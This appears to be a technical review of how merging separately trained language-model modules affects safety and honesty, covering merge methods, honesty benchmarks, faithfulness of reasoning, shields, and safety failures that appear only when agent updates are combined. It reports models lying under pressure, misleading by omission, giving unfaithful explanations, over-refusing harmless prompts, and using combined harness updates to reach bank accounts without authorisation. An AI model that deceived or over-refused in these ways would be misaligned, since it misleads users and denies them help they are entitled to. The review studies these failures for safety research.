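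Yang and colleagues rank the methods by their average relative gain on the three aims. RESM gained 15.0% on Llama and 3.4% on Mistral, compared with 10.2% and 1.5% for Hummer. Most of RESM's gain on Llama, however, comes from OR-Bench. If SaladBench were the only measure of harmlessness, the gains on Llama would be 2.9% for RESM, 2.5% for Hummer and 4.2% for Breadcrumbs. Answering 69% of harmless prompts instead of 27% makes a model much more useful, and the merged model gave only about 22 more unsafe replies out of 1,817. But this improvement is a reduction in over-refusal and doesn't show that merging made Llama safer.

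On Mistral, all 13 merges raised the safety score on SaladBench and lowered the honesty score on HaluEval-Wild, the latter by 0.4 to 6.1 points. The three data mixtures stayed within about 0.2 points of the base on HaluEval-Wild, so they preserved the honesty score better than any merge did. Most of the individual drops could be chance, and the merges don't count as 13 independent results because they share the same five models and the same queries.

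Training for the aims one after another did not protect honesty either. In a second experiment, the researchers trained each base model first for helpfulness and honesty, then for helpfulness and harmlessness, and finally for helpfulness alone. The second stage cut the honesty score on HaluEval-Wild from 56.0% to 52.2% for Llama and from 61.3% to 56.4% for Mistral. Merging with RESM gave 54.5% for Llama and 59.2% for Mistral, both higher than the scores after the final training stage.

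### How RESM works

RESM extends TSVM, which uses singular value decomposition. This splits a layer's weight changes into components, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength. TSVM keeps the strongest components from each model and adjusts their directions so that those of different models are orthogonal. The merged layer is

W = W₀ + Σ αᵢ Uᵢ Sᵢ Vᵢᵀ, summing over the models i

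where W₀ is the base's layer, U and V hold the adjusted directions, and S holds the strengths. RESM adds the weights αᵢ and a rule for how many components to keep.

The program counts a change as unusually large if it is more than three standard deviations above the average size in its row. To find αᵢ, it adds up the sizes of model i's large changes and divides by the total for all the models. If one model's large changes add up to 6 and those of the other four add up to 1 each, the first gets a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.1. This formula increases the influence of models with large outliers, although Yang and colleagues say in an appendix that it reduces it. A module with a few very large changes could therefore dominate a layer, as the refusal update did in the Gemma merges.

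The number of components kept is

k = d × (0.2 + 0.6Ω)

where d is the width of the layer and Ω is the share of weight changes smaller than 0.1. The aim is to keep more components in layers where training changed few weights. But the researchers trained for one pass through the data with a learning rate of at most 0.0000005, and even 2,000 steps at that rate would move a weight by only about 0.001. Unless the program rescales the changes first, Ω is close to 1 in every layer and k is always about 80% of d.

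Both additions helped somewhat. On Llama, the average gain was 13.0% for TSVM alone, 13.7% with the new weights, 13.6% with the new rule for k, and 15.0% with both.

### Does the honesty score measure honesty?

A model can raise its HaluEval-Wild score just by declining more queries. Zhu and colleagues collected five types of queries for the benchmark, including requests for inappropriate content, which safety training teaches models to decline.

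Mistral's results fit this concern. The copy trained for honesty had the highest HaluEval-Wild score of the six, 65.2%, and answered the fewest harmless OR-Bench prompts. The copy trained for helpfulness and harmlessness answered the most and had the lowest HaluEval-Wild score. The honesty copy's gain over the base is about 15 replies, which could have come from declining 15 more queries. Llama's results don't fit, since RESM made it answer far more harmless prompts and also raised its HaluEval-Wild score. A separate count of declined queries would show how much of each gain came from declining to answer.

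The test also cannot detect lying, because it compares a reply with a reference answer, not with what the model believes. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026), a philosophy paper, argues that honesty is broader than truthfulness and applies even to acts that don't involve stating anything.

Running a test like MASK on both the base and merged models would distinguish between the possible changes. In the earlier US poverty rate example, suppose the base model gives the correct 11.4% in both settings. The merged model's answer could then differ in one setting or both.

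| Neutral answer after merging | Press release after merging | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | Less accurate, still honest |
| 11.4% | "Below 5%" | Still accurate, now lying |
| 11.4% | No figure | Still accurate, now evasive |
| 15% | 11.4% | Says something true that it does not hold true |

The last row would look like a success on any test that checks only the press release.

Reporting the results by type of pressure would also help. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists MASK's six types, which include continuing a draft that contains falsehoods and standing by an earlier false statement. A helpfulness module might reduce honesty most on unfinished drafts, because the user wants the draft finished. With MASK's 1,000 public examples, chance alone would not usually produce a drop of about four points. But Ren and colleagues designed the test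 for explicit falsehoods, so it would miss a merged model that misleads by omission.

Nobody appears to have published MASK scores from before and after merging separately trained models. The closest result comes from *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), which added honesty directions to the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. The share of honest answers on MASK rose from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%, depending on the method, with smaller gains on questions about statistics. Adding a module can thus make a model more honest, but the experiment doesn't show whether honesty survives when it is combined with modules trained for something else.

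Other work on combining the three aims has the same gap. *When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead* (2026) tests its combined models on HoneSet, a set of 930 queries for checking whether a model is both factually correct and informative. It takes its examples of honesty from TruthfulQA.

### Merging models trained to explain themselves faithfully

A related property is faithfulness, meaning that a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026), Sun, Wang and colleagues trained adapters for Llama 3.1 8B, each to score well on one measure of faithfulness, then merged them in pairs by task arithmetic. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reprints the results.

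Each measure changes the written reasoning and records how much the probability of the original answer falls. If the model relies on its reasoning, cutting the reasoning short, inserting a mistake, or replacing the text with filler should lower that probability a lot. Rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning should have almost no effect. The table gives scores on multiple-choice science questions. Higher is better in the first three columns, and closer to zero is better in the last.

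| Model | Cut short | Mistake added | Filler | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 |
| Trained on "cut short" | 0.148 | 0.122 | 0.154 | −0.004 |
| Trained on "mistake added" | 0.119 | 0.191 | 0.163 | −0.038 |
| Trained on "filler" | 0.167 | 0.138 | 0.179 | −0.011 |
| Trained on "reworded" | 0.150 | 0.097 | 0.175 | −0.012 |
| Merge of "cut short" and "filler" | 0.376 | 0.226 | 0.380 | −0.040 |
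| Merge of "cut short" and "mistake added" | 0.307 | 0.331 | 0.308 | −0.025 |
| Merge of "mistake added" and "filler" | 0.236 | 0.250 | 0.266 | −0.060 |

All six possible merges, including the three not shown, did better than both of their component models on the first three measures but worse than the base model on rewording.

Sun and colleagues suggest that the adapter trained on rewording moves the weights in a different direction from the others, so adding its task vector works more like subtraction. This can't be the whole reason, because the worst rewording score came from a merge without that adapter. A better explanation is their observation that models score well on the first three measures by being sensitive to changes in the reasoning, but on the fourth by being stable. A merge that makes the answer depend more on the text could easily make it depend more on the exact wording too.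 Even before merging, training on added mistakes worsened the rewording score in 8 of 12 cases.

The gains are surprisingly large. On the "cut short" measure, the first merge in the table gained 0.256 over the base, more than three times the sum of its two parts' separate gains. Part of this gain may not come from combining different skills, because two similar task vectors can reinforce each other much as a higher merge strength would. The researchers also point out that all the measures are proxies, since nobody knows a model's true reasoning well enough to check them.

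Faithfulness differs from honesty because it concerns whether the stated reasoning produced the answer. A model writing a press release could reason, "The rate was 11.4%, but the client wants a lower figure, so I will say 5%." This reasoning may be faithful, but the press release is still a lie. A model could also give an answer it believes because the user hinted at it, then present a calculation that played no part in reaching it. The answer would be honest, but the explanation would be unfaithful. Better faithfulness after merging therefore helps catch lies, but it isn't evidence that the merged model lies less.

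### Why honesty may be harder to keep than refusal

Merging may threaten honesty more than refusal, because a model often decides whether to refuse in its first few tokens, whereas honesty depends on every claim in the answer. Suppose a merged model has a 99% chance of preserving each of the base model's decisions, independently of the others. A refusal that rests on one decision would survive 99% of the time, but an answer with 20 claims would survive intact only 82% of the time.

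The premise about refusals has good support. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that safety training mainly changes a model's predictions for the first few tokens. A model without safety training became nearly as safe as a trained one when it was made to begin its responses with a refusal phrase.

The evidence that merging damages honesty more is weaker. The 13 Mistral merges follow the predicted pattern, subject to the caveats about HaluEval-Wild. In all four merges by Choudhary and colleagues, refusals survived while the ability to grade harm did not, but the refusal update was much longer. Song and Zheng warn that a merged model's confidence may no longer match how often it is right, even if its accuracy holds. As counterevidence, the five-way Qwen merges lost most of their refusals under simple averaging, and TruthfulQA scores barely moved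 when four soft prompts were joined and rose with proxy-tuning.

Fine-tuning experiments are also relevant, since a fine-tuned model is the base model with one task vector added at full strength. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), mixing 1% misaligned examples into ordinary training data lowered a Qwen model's honesty by 25% with no general loss of ability, so a developer who tested only the new skill would not have noticed the drop.

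However, *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) suggests that such damage can be shallow. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on a question-answering dataset made it invent answers instead of admitting ignorance. The model's activations still showed which questions it could not answer, and a few more training steps restored its honesty.

Honesty may also depend on a small part of the network, even though it matters throughout the answer. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) ranked attention heads by how strongly they act when a model lies on instruction and when it agrees with a user's false claim. The two rankings shared 25 of their top 34 heads in Qwen3 8B, but only 7 of their top 26 in Gemma 2 9B. A merge might preserve honesty well if it left the shared heads unchanged, but changing them could cause several kinds of dishonesty at once.

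The most direct evidence against the argument comes from *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026). Models had to choose between an honest and a deceptive option in dilemmas where honesty led to a loss, such as losing a raise by crediting a colleague. Rewording the dilemma, sampling a new reply or adding random noise to the activations changed deceptive choices to honest ones much more often than the reverse. If a merge acted like random noise, it would tend to make these models more honest, but a merge moves the weights in trained directions. A single choice between two options also doesn't test whether every claim in a long answer stays honest.

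A refusal decided early in the reply is also easier to overturn, because a module that shifts the first token can remove the whole refusal. Some newer safety training therefore changes more of the reply. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains reasoning models so that their predictions differ from the base model's throughout the reasoning and the answer on harmful prompts, but stay close to them on ordinary prompts. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model write an assessment of the request before a token that decides whether to answer. If the structural argument is right, refusals trained as in *SAVeR²* should be harder to preserve in a merge than ordinary ones, because they depend on more of the reply. A developer could test this by merging the same mathematics module into a model trained this way and into one with ordinary safety training.

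## When safe parts make a safe whole, and when they do not

For most of the methods described so far, testing the parts separately cannot show that the whole is safe. A few combination rules do preserve the parts' safety, but only under strict conditions.

### Switching between safe policies

One such rule lets only one policy act at a time. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, train a set of skills, each its own policy, and a higher-level policy that picks which skill acts at each step. The method is designed to learn the skills from people's choices between pairs of example runs. It assumes these people have different goals but all prefer to avoid unsafe actions. The higher-level policy then learns a new task from a reward with no safety term.

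Lin and Brown define safety by a list of actions that are forbidden in particular states. They prove, as a corollary, that any policy that switches between skills is safe if safe runs are possible and each skill is optimal for a learned utility that ranks every safe run above every unsafe one. A run of the combined policy is a chain of segments, each produced by one skill, so if no segment contains a forbidden action, the chain can't contain one either.

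The proof needs each skill to be safe in every state where it might take over, not just in the states it reaches when it runs alone. Suppose one skill carries parts through a workshop and avoids the saw, while another never enters the workshop and so never learned about the saw. Each is safe alone, but the second may hit the saw if it takes over inside the workshop. Similarly, a language model that answers safely after its own opening words may not do so after another model's. Switching models mid-reply is therefore riskier than choosing one model for the whole reply.

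Real skills are never exactly optimal. If each falls short of the best utility by at most δ, a run has at most m segments and each violation carries a penalty of K, a second theorem limits the expected number of violations to mδ/K. This limit is too low because it ignores the reward a violation can bring. Suppose a safe action earns 0, an unsafe one earns 5, and K is 11. A skill that always takes the unsafe action scores 5 − 11 = −6, so it falls short by 6. The theorem's limit is therefore 6/11 (about 0.55) violations per segment, but the skill commits one in every segment.

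A small change repairs the bound when transitions are deterministic. Let B be the most that an unsafe segment's reward can exceed that of the best safe one. Each violation then lowers the utility by at least K − B, so the expected number of violations is at most mδ/(K − B). In the example, this bound is exactly one violation. Lin and Brown let the higher-level policy switch at every step, so m can be as large as the number of steps in the task.

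They tested the switching method in six simulated environments, using choices generated by a program from reward formulas rather than made by people. Its two versions committed 3% and 2% as many violations as a policy trained only on the task reward, and earned 93% and 92% of the reward of a method that had access to the true safety rule. Adding a reward learned from simulated choices to the task reward, with equal weights, led to 5% as many violations and 82% of the reward. In a navigation task, though, one version of switching had 17% as many violations as the task-only policy, compared with 10% for adding rewards. When the researchers randomly flipped some of the simulated choices, violations rose but task reward hardly changed, so a developer who watched only the task reward would have missed the problem.

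### Why adding values is not switching

Adding or averaging Q-functions can produce an action that neither policy would have chosen. Suppose one module steers a vehicle to the left of a tree and another steers it to the right. Each draws the vehicle's sideways position from a bell curve centred one metre from the tree, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. The vehicle hits the tree if it passes within half a metre of the tree's centre.

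A vehicle controlled by either module alone hits a tree 4.8% of the time. Averaging the modules' Q-functions gives a bell curve centred on the tree, and the vehicle hits it 90% of the time. Picking one module at random for each trip keeps the rate at 4.8%. Generalised policy improvement differs from this kind of switching because it can choose an action that none of the old policies would take.

Switching between modules is safe only if every module is already safe. Haarnoja and colleagues' stacking policy hit the tower in all ten runs, so a robot that switched to it at the wrong moment would have hit the tower too, whereas averaging worked. A mathematics module trained without any harmful requests may also be unsafe on its own.

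Switching also fails when the rule tolerates some risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that amounts to an agent entering one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room offers a safe action and one that leads to disaster. One policy takes the disastrous action only in the left room, and another takes it only in the right room. Each fails half the time, which satisfies a risk limit of 50%. But a policy that switches between them, following the first in the left room and the second in the right, fails every time.

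### Removing actions before any module chooses

A shield is a program that blocks a policy's unsafe actions. To build one, a developer lists the bad states, then works backwards, adding every state from which the agent cannot guarantee avoiding them. The shield permits only actions that cannot lead to a listed state, and the modules choose among those actions.

A shield works with any number of modules and any rule for combining them, because its guarantee does not depend on how the agent chooses. It also provides the veto that language models lack, since no module can bring back an action that the shield has removed.

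When the rule allows no risk, a shield can make every policy safe without interfering with any that were already safe. Heck and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general once the rule allows some risk. In the example with two rooms, suppose the agent proposes the disastrous action in the left room. The shield cannot observe what the agent would have done in the right room. If it blocks the action, it interferes with a policy that met the 50% limit. If it permits the action, it has to block the disastrous action in the right room, which interferes with the other acceptable policy.

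Heck and colleagues therefore build shields that always respect the limit and gradually become more permissive. The shield starts by permitting only the safest actions. It then adds choices that agents have actually made, but only if the riskiest policy the shield would then permit stays within the limit. The order matters, because a choice approved early can use up allowed risk that a more useful one would need later. With several modules, one module's risky choices could leave no room for those of the others.

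Shields can be built in parts. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides a large environment into regions and computes a shield for each. The agent can't always tell where it is, so the shields keep track of every state it might be in. The agent may take only actions that all the shields permit. The paper proves that the agent then never enters a bad state, as long as the regions cover every state and the model includes every possible transition. The theorem doesn't show that a permitted action always exists, since one shield might permit only "left" while another permits only "right".

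In four simulated tasks, agents without a shield committed an average of 3,153 violations during learning and 1,023 afterwards, while agents with either kind of shield committed none. After learning, 95% of shielded runs succeeded, compared with 40% of unshielded ones. Building the shield in parts was also much faster. For a grid with 401 states, computing the regional shields took 1,605 seconds, while computing a single shield exceeded the 100,000-second limit.

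A shield needs a list of bad states and a map of the possible transitions. For a language model writing one reply, the map is simple, but the list is hard to write. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token texts, and no known rule separates the harmful ones from the rest. A developer can train a classifier to identify harmful text, but the shield then guarantees only that the model avoids text the classifier flags. If the model talks with users or calls tools, the map is also incomplete.

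Shields work better on some of a language model's actions than on its words. Before an agent sends a payment, for example, a program can check the recipient against an approved list. This prevents payments to anyone else, but it doesn't stop the agent from lying about the payment.

### Capabilities that are dangerous only together

Two components can each be safe alone and still be unsafe together. Spera (2026) proves this in *Safety is Non-Compositional* with an example that has three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and a forbidden one, f. Any system with both u₁ and u₂ gains f. For instance, u₁ could be reading customer records, u₂ sending email outside the company, and f leaking the records.

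Spera calls a set of capabilities safe if applying all the rules repeatedly never adds a forbidden capability.

- Starting from {u₁}, the rule doesn't apply because u₂ is missing, so the set stays {u₁} and is safe.
- Starting from {u₂}, the rule doesn't apply because u₁ is missing, so the set stays {u₂} and is safe.
- Starting from {u₁, u₂}, the rule applies and the set becomes {u₁, u₂, f}, which is unsafe.

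The example needs a rule with at least two requirements. If every rule had just one, any capability the combined system could gain would already be available to one of its parts. Spera acknowledges that the mathematical point is not new and that security researchers have long studied similar failures. The paper's contribution is to apply the point to AI agents. In 42.6% of recorded runs of agents using several tools, a step needed more than one earlier capability. This figure measures how common such rules are, but not how often they lead to harm.

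This definition of safety assumes that a system never loses a capability, and it counts a system as unsafe if it could do something forbidden, even if it always refuses. It also implies that every subset of a safe set is safe, so adding a component can never make an unsafe system safe. The theory therefore cannot represent the effect of a refusal module or a shield. The theorem is good evidence against approving an agent's tools one by one, but it applies less to value modules, which change what a model chooses rather than what it can do.

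Spera also shows that a system is unsafe exactly when it contains a minimal unsafe set, which is an unsafe set that becomes safe if any one member is removed. Spera states that recognising such a set is coNP-complete, which would make it very hard in general. This appears to be a mistake, because a program can check a set quickly by applying the rules to the whole set, then again with each member removed in turn. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets is hard, because there can be exponentially many.

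### Updates that fail only in combination

*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports such failures in experiments on harnesses, the software around a language model that supplies its memory, prompts, skills and tools. The researchers kept the model, Qwen3-32B, fixed and used existing automatic methods to update its harness. These updates were not value modules, and nobody designed them to cause harm.

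In the paper's example, an existing rule gives a group of authorised users access to bank accounts. A prompt update adds Bob to the group, and a memory update adds the details of a bank account. Bob can use the account only after both updates, because the prompt update alone leaves him with no account to use and the memory update alone leaves him without access.

For each pair of updates, the researchers ran the agent with neither update, with each one alone and with both. They counted a pair only if the agent was safe without the updates and remained safe and useful with each one alone. For triples, they required the same of all seven smaller configurations. They also inspected the agent's tool calls and other behaviour to confirm that each failure came from the combination.

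| Benchmark | Pairs counted | Unsafe pairs | Triples counted | Unsafe triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 138 | 15 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | not analysed | not analysed |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 578 | 3 (0.5%) |

The 18 unsafe triples show that testing every update alone and in pairs is not enough, but the percentages are a poor guide to how often such failures happen elsewhere. All the AgentDojo cases used variants of one refund request and combinations of 11 updates, so they are far from independent. Zhang and colleagues say they were not trying to estimate how common the failures are in deployed systems.

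In the earlier log-odds example with three modules, a developer could predict the total loss of refusals by adding the modules' separate effects. In the bank example, neither update shows an effect when tested alone, so the developer has nothing to add. Merged weights can show both patterns because their Taylor expansion has terms for single modules, for pairs and, from the third order onwards, for triples.

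Testing the complete system can also miss a failure if the tests never activate the relevant updates. When the researchers applied an existing method that re-tests the whole harness after each update, 6, 1 and 5 of the unsafe pairs on the three benchmarks still caused violations. Their own monitor predicts which groups of updates might interact and, when every update in a group is active, checks the agent's next action before it takes effect. This left 2, 0 and 1 failures while checking only 20% to 34% of actions. However, the check used the benchmark's own definition of a violation, and a deployed agent would seldom have a definition that reliable.

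### Agents that choose separately

Parts can also fail together because each changes the environment the others learned in. Zhao and Li give two conditions and show that, if both hold, the agents in a team can safely combine their old policies separately. "Safely" here means that the team's total value never falls below that of its best stored joint policy, which is a different requirement from avoiding harm.

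One condition, selection alignment, is that the team's best joint actions are exactly those produced when each agent picks its own best action. Two robots meeting in a corridor violate this condition because they can pass if both keep left or both keep right, but may collide if each chooses separately between these equally good options. The other condition, value validity, is that each agent's stored values stay correct when its teammates change their behaviour. This holds if an agent's movements and rewards depend only on its own actions.

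Zhao and Li tested two agents collecting rewards on a small grid. When the agents had separate targets, they earned about 38 by choosing separately, compared with 23 by switching between joint policies together. When they competed for the same area, the return from choosing separately fell from 38.8 to 7.1 as the probability that a conflict over a square caused a collision rose from 0 to 1. The return from switching together stayed at about 31. The stored values left out the collision penalty, so the test doesn't show how much of the fall came from the change in teammates alone.

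Controlled decoding can violate value validity in the same way, because its value function assumes that the frozen language model will finish the reply alone.

### The number of combinations

With 20 modules, there are 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 1,048,575 combinations of one or more modules. Running HarmBench's 400 text prompts on every pair would generate 76,000 replies, and running them on every combination would generate about 419 million. A 21st module would double the number of combinations. If the developer can also set each module to one of five strengths or turn it off, 20 modules have about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ possible settings.

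A developer who always ships the same 20 modules at the same strengths needs to test only that combination. The larger numbers matter when users choose their own modules or when the system turns modules on and off for each request.

Testing several pairs at once greatly reduces the work, since eight well-chosen combinations are enough to test every pair of 20 modules with both on, both off, and each on without the other. But each test also has many other modules switched on, and one of those modules could hide a dangerous interaction by making the model refuse. The eight tests would also miss many combinations of three modules.

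Some value modules make a system safer, so a successful test of all 20 together would not be enough to approve every smaller combination. Nineteen skill modules and a refusal module might pass every test together, but the system could become unsafe if a user removed the refusal module. A single successful test of the full set would be enough if value modules behaved like Spera's capabilities.
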